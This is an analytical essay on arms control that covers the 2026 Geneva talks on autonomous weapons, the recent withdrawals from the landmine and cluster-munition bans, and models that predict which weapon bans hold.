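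The official deadline was 6 p.m. on Friday. At about that time Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged the others to compromise, saying "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). States had agreed to finish the work by 2028 but had not decided whether the result would be binding.

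Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded to ABC News that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The wording of earlier mandates supports both readings. In 2021 the CCW's members told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The 2026 mandate asks for the instrument itself and sets a date, which is some progress. But it repeats the verb "elaborate" from 2021, and states have still not agreed to write law.

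The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the work ahead would establish which weapons humanitarian law should prohibit and which it should only regulate, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is broadly the two-tier approach. But his description does not bind the members, and they had removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions from the binding text.

### Why Russia and the United States refused

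The United States prefers to let each government impose its own controls in line with the law of war, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). American officials have argued for years that existing law is adequate and that autonomy could save civilians by making attacks more accurate. The Pentagon's directive already required that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

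These policies suggest that the United States objects mostly to being bound. It had accepted some form of human judgement, and a division between prohibited and regulated weapons, as long as it kept the right to interpret and change the rules itself.

Russia has questioned whether there is anything to negotiate. In a 2017 paper for the expert group, it complained that no working examples of the weapons existed and warned that limits on them could hold back civilian technology based on the same methods. It too maintained that existing law was enough. The complaint about working examples is weaker now, because armed forces have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts. But a government at war has more reason than it had in 2017 to protect such weapons from regulation.

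In Geneva, Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates suspected this was a tactic. ABC News attributes both countries' resistance to wanting fewer restrictions on developing the weapons. Neither government says so, but their conduct fits that explanation better than a dispute over definitions. Russia rejected the 2 a.m. draft even though it contained no definition and no commitment to binding rules.

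### What the softer demand achieved

The campaign's change of position is a rough test of whether asking for less wins over opponents of a ban. It did not win over the two most important ones. The demand shrank from a ban on all fully autonomous weapons to a two-tier treaty, and then, during the week in Geneva, to an instrument of unknown legal force. Russia objected at each stage of the negotiations. Narrowing a rule can win over a government that dislikes its breadth, as it did when negotiators on blinding lasers narrowed their text to suit the United States, but it does little to persuade a government that does not want any new rule.

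The test is imperfect because Russia was fighting a war, was in open conflict with the European Union over who could speak, and might have blocked any proposal in 2026. No one can know how the conference would have treated a demand for a complete ban, but the United States would have had even more reason to refuse it, since it would have covered weapons the country already had in service.

Softer demands seem to have attracted other governments. Thirty states supported a ban in 2020, and 98 supported a binding instrument in 2026. The two figures measure different things, and part of the increase must come from the spread of armed drones in recent wars. Still, France and Germany had long resisted a comprehensive ban, and by October 2026 they were asking for a mandate to negotiate. A proposal that left most of their weapons legal was easier for them to support. Under the consensus rule, however,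 their support could not override Russia's objection.

Rosert and Sauer's other two recommendations fared no better. The United States and Russia removed ethical objections, among other passages, from the expert group's report, and the consensus rule had not been reformed. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has changed from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". Changing the rule also requires consensus. Before the conference, Russia was withholding consent even from the rules of procedure at smaller meetings, so it would almost certainly have vetoed a proposal for majority voting. The majority could have tried to force a vote anyway, but that might have driven out the countries the CCW exists to keep involved.

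### Whether to leave the CCW

Before the conference had finished, Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, said the draft under discussion looked designed to keep talks trapped in a "dysfunctional consensus process". Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process like those that produced the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

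Thirteen years of discussion have produced no rule on autonomous weapons, and the convention has not restricted another type of weapon since it amended the mine protocol in 1996. Under the new mandate, Russia and the United States can still block a binding text in 2028. Meanwhile armies are buying the weapons, and each year more of them will have training, factories and battle plans to defend, a stage blinding lasers had not reached when the convention banned them in 1995.

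Conditions for a change of forum are also better than when Rosert and Sauer advised against one. They estimated that a new rule usually needs support from about a third of the world's states, including some influential ones, before it spreads. The 98 states in Geneva were about half of the UN's 193 members, and in October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. The seven states that proposed negotiations could provide the leadership that was missing in 2020, though none has yet offered to host a separate process as Canada and Norway did.

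This support may shrink outside the CCW. The 42 countries for which Brazil spoke in 2025 said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", where they could expect any rule to bind their rivals as well. France, Germany and Italy might hesitate to give up weapons that Russia would keep. Unlike giving up mines, giving up autonomous drones would do little for a country's own civilians, and the country might lose a battle against an army that has them. Under a two-tier treaty, countries could keep most such drones under human control. They would have less to give up, so this approach might prove more useful for recruiting members outside the CCW than it was for persuading Russia inside it.

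The best argument for staying is that Russia, the United States and Israel make these weapons and oppose binding rules, so a treaty without them would leave out the armies whose conduct matters most. Such a treaty could still influence them, as the mine ban influenced the United States for a time. But the mine ban's influence depended on journalists and campaigners being able to recognise a mine and say who had laid it. An army accused of using an autonomous weapon can say that a person was in control, and few outsiders could prove otherwise.

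Governments can work in more than one forum at once. The 1996 rules on mines remained in force alongside the Ottawa ban, and the CCW kept discussing cluster munitions for three years after other states had banned them. A group of willing governments could start work on a treaty now and take part in the CCW talks until 2028, though hesitant governments may use the CCW mandate as a reason to wait. A majority vote in another forum could settle the definition for the states that joined, but they would still need a way to check whether a person had controlled an attack.

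## Why states leave a ban

Governments that write a treaty outside the CCW can agree on stricter terms, but they depend on one another to stay in it. Starting in late 2025, five European countries left the Mine Ban Treaty within two months. They were the first to leave since it took effect in 1999, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the mine-clearance charity MAG. Ukraine, which cannot withdraw while it is at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025.

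### The terms of withdrawal

Under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty, a government that wants to leave must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council and fully explain its reasons, though nobody has to accept them. The country remains bound for six months after that. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has the same terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and has no wartime clause, but a country that leaves must cite "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests.

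The wartime clause is meant to stop governments from dropping the ban when mines look most useful. It also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Finland's prime minister said in April 2025 that the country faced no immediate military threat, and that leaving would help it prepare for changes in its security.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) gives the dates for the mine treaty:

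| Country | Treaty | Notice given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | Left in March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | Left on 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | Left on 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | Landmines | 18 July 2025 (suspension) | Disputed |

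In a joint statement on 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine ban. They said military threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in the weapons they might use. Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. Lithuania's parliament had approved leaving the cluster munitions treaty in July 2024, also because of security concerns after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to *Follow-up initiatives and challenges*, a chapter of Petrova's course.

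At least 22 parties to the mine ban expressed concern, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the withdrawals "particularly troubling". The International Campaign to Ban Landmines nonetheless describes the public response from other parties as relatively muted. They could do little except object, because the five countries had followed the treaty's procedure for withdrawing.

### Ukraine's suspension

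Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022. In November and December 2024 the United States announced that it was sending Ukraine anti-personnel mines, which it said would help against Russian soldiers attacking on foot. As a party to the treaty banning these mines, Ukraine had promised not to acquire any. There were also growing signs that its forces were laying mines and that Ukrainian companies were making them. Ukraine's suspension of the treaty was therefore partly an attempt to find a legal basis for what it was already doing.

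Under a Ukrainian bill, the suspension of the mine ban would last until the end of the war, and the bill listed criteria for deciding when the war had ended. The legal argument relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases lets a state suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argued that it had joined the ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. On this view, Russia's invasion removed one of the conditions on which Ukraine had agreed to give up mines.

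The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations, so Ukraine knew the ban would apply in any war, whoever started it. The campaign also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention prevents the rule on changed circumstances from applying during armed conflict. This overstates Article 73, which provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities.

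The withdrawal clause is a better argument against letting Ukraine suspend its obligations. The clause stops a country from leaving the treaty during a war, and it makes little sense to then allow a suspension of all obligations until the war ends, which would have the same effect. But the clause is harsh on Ukraine, because Russia never joined the treaty and so the ban binds only the country it invaded.

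### Back to rules on careful use

The five countries that withdrew have moved from a ban back to regulation. All of them belong to the CCW's amended mine protocol of 1996, which limits how they can lay mines and includes rules on fenced minefields and self-destructing mines. The four defence ministers also promised to keep protecting civilians under the law of war.

Finland has published the most detailed plans. It is preparing to restart domestic production (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). It intends to buy a million mines for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*). It aims to restore the stockpile to its size before Finland joined the ban in 2012 (程, 2026, *芬蘭擬佈百萬枚反人員地雷! 2030年代前恢復禁雷公約前庫存*). One model will explode when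 someone pulls a tripwire and the other when someone steps on it. All conscripts will learn to lay the mines, but Finland says it does not intend to lay any in peacetime. By late October 2026 it had not signed a contract.

Lithuania and Poland have also said they will make mines. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), none of the five countries is among the governments that the 2026 *Landmine Monitor* found to have used mines. So far the withdrawals have led to plans and budgets but not to new minefields.

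A promise of responsible use would be hard to keep during an invasion. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Lieutenant General Leonīds Kalniņš, pointed out that watching minefields around the clock would take a lot of people even in peacetime. The 1996 protocol's exception for minefields lost to an enemy would matter because these countries want mines mainly to slow a Russian advance across their own territory. Their own civilians would then return to unmarked minefields.

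### Threat, usefulness or example

The Russian threat best explains which countries left. All five border Russia, and no other party has withdrawn. Russia was already outside the treaty when each of them joined, so its absence alone cannot explain why they left in 2025. But its absence mattered more once they feared an invasion, because they would have had to defend themselves without a weapon that Russia could use.

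Norway also borders Russia, but it has stayed in the treaty and criticised the withdrawals. Its border is about 200 kilometres long, compared with Finland's 1,340, so it may have less use for mines. Norway also built part of its reputation on helping to create both treaties, so it has more to lose by leaving.

It is less clear that new evidence changed anyone's view of how useful mines are. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not see anti-personnel mines as a "critical and necessary capability". The Latvian armed forces studied the question in January 2024 and advised against leaving the treaty. Kalniņš said that other weapons could do the job better and that mines did not work well against mechanised infantry. In December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, Estonia's commander, Major General Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that there was currently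 no need to withdraw.

In Estonia and Latvia, at least, political leaders probably changed course more than their generals did. Military opinion could have changed for good reasons, since Russian minefields had obstructed Ukrainian forces and the Russian army often attacked on foot, but Estonia's commander already knew this in December 2024. In their joint statement, the ministers also emphasized keeping options open more than any task that only mines could perform. Finland completed a review in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained new evidence.

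The example of other countries probably affected the timing. Lithuania had already shown that a NATO member could leave one of these treaties, and the United States had sent mines to a country that belonged to the ban. When four governments act together, each is likely to attract less criticism than it would alone. As late as October 2024, Finland joined the other Nordic countries in a statement reaffirming their commitment to the mine ban and urging all states to join.

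However, the same threat could have led each government to withdraw independently. A group of Finnish legislators and former officials was campaigning for withdrawal in November 2024, months before neighbouring governments announced their plans. The withdrawals have also had little visible influence on countries that do not border Russia. Lebanon joined the treaty although Israel, a neighbour it has repeatedly fought, has not.

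### How far the bans still hold

Landmines and other explosives left behind by war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that at least 1,955 of them died. Civilians made up about 84 percent of the casualties, and half of the civilians were children.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to this total. The five withdrawals can explain very little of it, because the earliest took effect in the last week of 2025. Most of the increase came from Syria:

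| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 6,279 | 6,929 | +650 |
| Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 | +587 |
| Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 | −138 |

Many Syrians returned home after the Assad government fell in December 2024 and found mines and unexploded munitions there. In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents lay mines. Neither country has joined the treaty, and together they accounted for half the world's recorded casualties.

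These totals are a poor measure of whether the mine ban is working, because they include unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines that armed groups make themselves. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines are more relevant, and they also rose, tripling between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011.

The 2026 *Landmine Monitor* found that five governments had used mines: Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine. Of these, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. Armed groups also laid mines in several member countries, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria.

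Another possible breach shows how hard it is to enforce the ban. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, also a party to the treaty, of laying new mines along their disputed border. After a Thai soldier lost a leg in an explosion, the two countries fought for four days. Cambodia said the mines were old, but a specialist who studied photographs of them concluded they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Thailand requested an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, using a treaty procedure, and Cambodia replied in October. But the treaty has no permanent inspectors to establish who laid the mines, and the 2026 *Landmine Monitor* attributes them only to unconfirmed actors.

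Most members still appear to keep the ban. Thirty-two have finished clearing their mined land, according to the International Human Rights Clinic. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance teams around the world destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025. Support for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution on the mine ban has also grown, from 142 votes in 1997 to 173 in December 2024, when only Russia voted against it. But these votes are weak evidence of what a government will do under threat, since all five countries that left the ban had supported the resolution.

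American restraint has become less certain. The transfers to Ukraine broke a June 2022 promise by President Joe Biden's administration not to export anti-personnel mines. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* predicts that President Donald Trump's landmine policy will further complicate efforts against the weapon.

Only Lithuania has left the ban on cluster munitions, but the ban has done little to limit their use in the war in Ukraine. The *Follow-up initiatives and challenges* chapter reports 1,172 casualties worldwide in 2022, the most since 2010. Attacks caused 987 of them, including 890 in Ukraine. In 2021, monitors had recorded no casualties from new attacks. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons in the war, and neither ever joined the convention.

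## Which factors predicted the outcomes

In 2014, Finland and Ukraine suggested that they might leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Scharre and Lamberth noted this in 2022 and thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine might make other countries doubt that international goodwill was worth giving up a useful defensive weapon. Three years later, five countries began to leave. The forecast was rough, but it fitted a general model of when states accept or drop limits on weapons. Two legal scholars have proposed similar models.

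### Three models

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) complained that no theory explained why states accept limits on some weapons but reject them on others that seem similar. Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, proposed six criteria to tell the two groups apart: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety.

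Scharre and Lamberth summarise how each factor works. States resist limits on an effective weapon, especially one that reaches targets nothing else can, and on a weapon their forces already use widely. A weapon whose wounds military hospitals know how to treat is also hard to ban. Novelty has sometimes helped restrictions and sometimes hindered them. Governments tried early on to restrict aerial bombing but resisted limits on submarines. Powerful states often try to suppress a weapon that might upset the existing order, usually without success. A weapon with a bad public reputation is easier to restrict.

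Rebecca Crootof, who criticized the laser precedent, studied only bans. She counts a ban as successful if states adopt it and it limits their use of the weapon. Her eight factors include several of Watts's concerns, as well as the wording of the ban and which states support it. She thinks public opinion matters, but calls it "far from decisive".

Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists and sorted the factors into two groups. The first determines how much states want a limit. Each government weighs the weapon's military value against its horror, which includes the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and any threat to political stability. The second determines whether a limit can work. Everyone needs to know what the limit forbids, armed forces have to be able to obey it in practice, and each side needs some way to see whether the others are complying. A limit is also more likely to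 work when fewer states have to agree. A limit on nuclear weapons can fail because governments value the weapons too much, whereas the rules on submarines failed largely because crews could not follow them.

| | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness | Usefulness; lack of alternatives | Value, weighed against horror |
| Harm | Medical compatibility; disruptiveness | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects | Horror, including threats to stability |
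| Public opinion | Notoriety | Campaigns and public opinion | Not a separate factor |
| The weapon's history | Novelty; deployment | Earlier law on the weapon | Earlier rules on similar weapons |
| The rule | | Narrow and clear ban | Clear line; ability to comply; verification |
| The parties | | How many support it, and which | How many are needed |

All of Watts's criteria describe the weapon or people's opinion of it, so they give the same forecast for a ban as for rules on careful use. This is a weakness for weapons that have had both, such as landmines. A more basic problem is that all three models use factors chosen by studying cases whose outcomes were already known, so the models will fit those cases better than new ones.

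### A recount of 44 attempts

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, and give a verdict on each. A count by type of rule gives these totals:

| Type of rule | Attempts | Largely held | Failed, collapsed or soon lapsed | Mixed, unknown or overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use only | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
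| Ban on both possession and use | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules on how to use the weapon | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Limit on deployment | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Limit on possession, production or ownership | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Limit on spread | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Limit on numbers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Limit on testing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban proposed but never adopted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The three attempts to regulate use concern submarines, landmines under the 1980 protocol, and incendiary weapons. The first two failed, and the third had mixed results. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons has obvious gaps. It forbids armies to drop them from aircraft in civilian areas but is more lenient about ground-launched ones, and its definition leaves out munitions that start fires as one of several effects. Many governments supported informal talks on the protocol, but Cuba and Russia blocked the proposal in 2021, 2022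 and 2023, according to *Follow-up initiatives and challenges*.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans usually last better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Their explanation, as with gas and bombing, is that a simple limit is clear to both sides, whereas either side can gradually stretch a rule that has conditions.

The numbers seem at first to support them. Of 16 bans on use, 12 largely held, including the four that also cover possession. None of the three sets of rules on use clearly held. If the type of rule made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 28 chance that none of those three would be among the successes. These counts leave out three ancient bans with unknown results and the 1868 ban on small exploding projectiles, which technology overtook.

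That calculation ignores that the bans and the rules also differed in purpose. All three sets of rules were meant to protect civilians, whereas most of the successful bans on use were meant to spare soldiers unnecessary suffering. Purpose predicted the outcomes at least as well as the choice between a ban and rules did. States largely kept eight of the nine bans or rules with a clear outcome whose only listed purpose was to prevent unnecessary suffering. They largely kept only two of the seven adopted solely to reduce civilian casualties.

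Comparing bans and rules within that group of seven is fairer. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions held, while a 1907 ban on bombing undefended cities failed and an earlier ban on dropping explosives from balloons soon lapsed. Two of the four bans succeeded, then, and none of the three sets of rules did. Chance alone would place both successes among the bans two times in seven. The difference still favours Scharre and Lamberth's view, but seven cases are too few to establish much.

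### Useful weapons and lenient rules

Another reason to doubt that the type of rule explains the difference is that governments may ban the weapons they can do without and regulate the ones they want to keep. Regulations would then fail more often because armies have stronger reasons to break them, and a ban on the same weapons might have failed too.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked where the 1930 and 1936 rules on submarine warfare did not. But no such ban took effect, because France, Japan and others valued submarines too highly to accept one. The value they placed on submarines would also have put pressure on any ban once war began.

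Landmines offer a better test because the weapon stayed much the same while the rule changed. Armies widely ignored the 1980 rules, and parties to the 1997 ban have complied with it much better. But the parties also changed, because governments that supported a ban chose to join the Ottawa process while several of those that valued mines most stayed out. A treaty among willing states should have a better record than one that also includes reluctant states, whatever its terms. The recent withdrawals suggest that even the willing states' commitment depended on how much they thought they might need mines.

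In a third comparison, a narrow rule against gas failed in 1915, and a broader one largely held between the main armies of the Second World War. But by then armies knew how little gas had achieved in the trenches, and each side had plenty of it to retaliate with.

The count also depends on how one classifies each rule. Scharre and Lamberth list the 1907 rule on bombing as a ban on use, but when they explain why it failed, they treat it as a rule that permitted bombing in some circumstances. The second description is more accurate because the rule protected only undefended places, and Germany justified its attack on Warsaw by saying the city was defended. Reclassifying the rule would strengthen their claim, since 12 of 15 bans would then count as successes, compared with none of the four sets of rules that permitted some use.

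Consistency would require the same treatment for rules that succeeded, whose exceptions are easier to overlook. Several powers joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol on condition that they could retaliate with gas if attacked with it, and the laser protocol lets armies use other lasers that may blind people by accident. If both count as conditional rules, the totals become 10 successes in 13 bans and two in six sets of rules. Bans still succeeded more often, but by a smaller margin.

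The rest of the table shows that partial limits can last. Six of the seven limits on deployment largely held, including the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed, although both left most of the nuclear arsenal alone. Scharre and Lamberth note that the complicated agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union applied in peacetime and needed only two parties. No submarine captain or bomber crew had to interpret them under fire. The record therefore gives much more reason to doubt rules on how to fight with a weapon than to doubt regulation in general.

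The number of parties seems to affect how long such agreements last. The treaty on missile defences, the INF Treaty and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe all collapsed, which Scharre and Lamberth attribute to the end of a world with two dominant powers. In 2022 they still counted the limits on long-range nuclear weapons as a success. New START, which set such limits, expired in February 2026, after the United States said it wanted an agreement that included China.

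### When to judge a rule

New START's expiry also shows how much the judgment of a rule depends on when it is made. Some rules that looked like failures later became the basis for better ones. Britain had developed bullets that expand inside the body for use in colonial wars, and in 1899 it opposed a ban on them. Other governments supported the ban partly because it would take an advantage away from Britain. Supporters could point to the 1868 declaration against exploding projectiles, which caused similar wounds. By 1907 Britain had accepted the ban. The same concern about needless injury later led states to outlaw fragments that X-rays cannot detect.

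The law on bombing took much longer to develop. The balloon ban of 1899 was meant to last only five years, and governments never adopted the stricter rules that lawyers drafted in 1923. The League of Nations invoked the 1923 draft when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, but in 1945 these efforts would still have looked like a complete failure. States did not agree on detailed rules to protect civilians from attack, including from the air, until 1977.

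It is therefore too simple to call a rule a success or a failure when the process may run for a century. But if every failure can count as the foundation of a later success, no result could show that an early rule was useless. The law's later progress also did little for the people killed by bombing between 1907 and 1977. It is more informative to ask separately whether a rule restrained armies while it was meant to apply, and whether it made a later rule easier to write. The 1899 declaration on gas shells failed to restrain armies but, if Price is right about the taboo, made a later rule easier to write.

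### Weapons that never had a campaign

Any list of treaties and negotiations leaves out weapons that nobody seriously tried to ban. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter 2011) found that international campaigners had ignored at least as many comparable weapons as had been banned after campaigns since the early 1990s. It compares landmines and blinding lasers, which campaigners took up, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which they mostly had not taken up at the time. Depleted uranium is a dense metal that armies use in armour-piercing shells, and critics say it harms the health of people living in former war zones.

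Carpenter argues that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. When one of them adopts an issue, others follow, and when it declines, the issue tends to gain little support. The case of autonomous weapons soon provided an informal test of this idea. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, also by Carpenter, recounts that a few specialists had been warning about the weapons since 2004 with almost no response from larger groups. Human Rights Watch published its report calling for a ban in 2012, and within a month nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. The weapons had not suddenly become more harmful, and depleted uranium still received less attention even though some people said it had harmed them.

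People who work for such organisations describe their choices in a similar way. In focus groups reported in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), they mentioned five sets of influences, but when they discussed particular issues, they most consistently brought up two of them, the nature of the issue and relations between the organisations in the network.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, doubt that the large organisations have so much control. They studied six disarmament campaigns through interviews, links between websites and the careers of the people who ran the campaigns. The same small group of professionals repeatedly held leading positions, often after changing employer. In this account, campaigners choose weapons that suit their skills and contacts, and they start a campaign when an earlier one frees up time and money or to reach an issue before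 someone else does. Autonomous weapons were a poor target by the usual standards because there were no victims to photograph, no simple message and no government sponsor, and two other weapons campaigns were already under way.

These two explanations imply different biases in the known cases. If gatekeepers choose campaigns that they expect to win, bans will look easier to achieve than they are. If professionals choose what suits their expertise, that bias should be smaller, but the campaigns will resemble one another. The landmine, cluster munition and autonomous weapons campaigns shared many people and methods, so it is hard to infer from their different results what a different kind of campaign might have achieved. In either case, nobody can calculate from the famous campaigns alone how often campaigns against weapons succeed.

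### Scoring the cases

The next table applies the main factors from the three models to the principal cases. "Value" means the value to the states, armies or industries that already had the technology or expected to have it. "Clear line" refers to the ban that campaigners or governments proposed, whether or not anyone adopted it. Scoring the adopted text would be circular, because a ban usually has a clearer line than a set of conditions.

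| Case | Value | Good substitute | Harm evident | Large campaign | In service | Clear line | Breaches visible | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1925 | Low | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, once used | Ban on use |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Low | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | With inspectors | Full ban |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Yes | Barely | No | No | Yes | Partly | Ban on use |
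| Asbestos, from the 1990s | Falling | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bans in about 70 countries |
| Incendiary weapons, 1980 | Medium | Partly | Yes | Some | Yes | Partly | Yes, once used | Rules |
| Landmines, 1980 and 1996 | Medium | Partly | Yes | By 1996 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rules |
| Landmines, 1997 | Medium | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Ban without leading powers |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Medium | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once used | Ban without leading powers |
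| Submarines, 1922–36 | High | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rules |
| Nuclear weapons, 1946–2017 | High | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With inspectors | Limits; ban without any holder |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | High | No | No | No | Barely | Yes | Partly | Rules |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | High | No | Disputed | Yes | Some | No | Barely | No binding rule yet |

The best predictors were a technology's value and whether it had a good substitute. The four technologies with low or falling value all had good substitutes, and all were banned. None of the four with high value and no good substitute ended in a ban that its main holders accepted. This agrees with Crootof and Watts, who both consider a weapon's effectiveness probably the most important factor. Asbestos, a case from outside warfare, also supports this. Its dangers were known for decades while governments relied on dust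 limits, and bans spread once manufacturers had other fibres.

For technologies of medium value, whether a campaign ended in a ban or in regulation depended largely on the forum. The CCW, which works by consensus, produced regulations for landmines and incendiary weapons. The Ottawa and Oslo processes, which no opponent could block, produced bans on landmines and cluster munitions. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’ Has Just Been Cleared*, both campaigns left the CCW after a single failed attempt. The forum had less influence over which states joined. Supporters of a nuclear ban also moved to a body without a veto and got their treaty, but no nuclear-armed state accepted it.

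The amount of harm a technology caused is a poor predictor of whether governments banned it. Nuclear weapons are the most destructive on the list, and submarines had killed thousands of civilians by 1918, yet governments kept both. They banned blinding lasers when there were hardly any known victims. Campaign size is also a poor predictor. Protests against nuclear weapons were by far the largest, while the laser ban needed only a few governments, the ICRC and a small number of private organisations. Campaigns may still matter a great deal when a technology is of medium value, since it is hard to imagine the 1997 mine ban without one.

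The laser case gives some support to Watts's point about deployment, since the American army had ordered only 20 laser rifles. But states also banned gas, landmines and cluster munitions when they had large stocks of them, and scientists accepted rules instead of a ban for recombinant DNA when few laboratories could make it. Early action seems to make a ban easier without making it likely.

A clear line could be drawn for almost every weapon here, including submarines and nuclear weapons, so having one was not enough to produce a ban. The lack of one is still a serious problem for autonomous weapons. Verification does not distinguish bans from rules either. The 1925 ban on gas, the laser protocol and the mine ban have no permanent inspectors, while inspectors have spent decades checking nuclear plants in countries that gave up the bomb. The ability to detect a breach matters more for whether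 a limit lasts, particularly when each side holds back only because the other does.

### What people could have known in advance

These scores are rough judgements affected by hindsight, especially the scores for military value. In early 1995 the US Army still wanted its laser rifles, so an observer might reasonably have rated their value as medium. The low score became obvious only after the Pentagon had given them up. Similarly, most delegates at The Hague in 1899 thought of submarines as boats for guarding coasts, and would have rated them much lower than admirals did 20 years later.

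Governments can also change their minds about a weapon as their position relative to rivals changes. Britain refused to join the balloon ban of 1899, when some in its army hoped that new weapons would make up for the army's small size. By 1907 it wanted to extend the ban because it feared that aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy, which had made progress in aviation, were now opposed. A government may even support a ban because it expects the weapon to be very useful to another country. A single score for a weapon's value misses how that value varies between countries and over time.

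Gas and nuclear weapons showed that a weapon's horror is just as hard to estimate before anyone has used it. Scharre and Lamberth think a preventive ban is more likely to succeed if it focuses on what a weapon is meant to do, as the laser protocol does, because negotiators are unlikely to predict the technical details correctly.

Several other factors are easier to establish early: who already has the weapon, whether a forum gives those states a veto, what alternatives their armed forces have, and whether outsiders could detect a breach. In 1980 a careful observer could have predicted that the CCW would not ban landmines, because the states that wanted to keep them could block a ban. The ban that 122 states signed 17 years later would have been much harder to predict, because it depended on evidence that did not yet exist, the end of the Cold War, and a Canadian minister's decision to set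 a date for signing.

### Whether the demand itself matters

Demands for a complete ban preceded different outcomes. Britain wanted to abolish submarines and got rules on attacking merchant ships. Some governments wanted to ban landmines in the 1970s and got rules. Others made the same demand in the 1990s, with different evidence, supporters and a different forum, and eventually got a ban. This suggests that the demand alone has little influence, but the comparison is incomplete because few well-known campaigns asked only for rules from the start.

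Campaigners gained the United States' support on blinding lasers by asking for less, but softening the demand on autonomous weapons, as Rosert and Sauer recommended, has not yet gained Russia's support.

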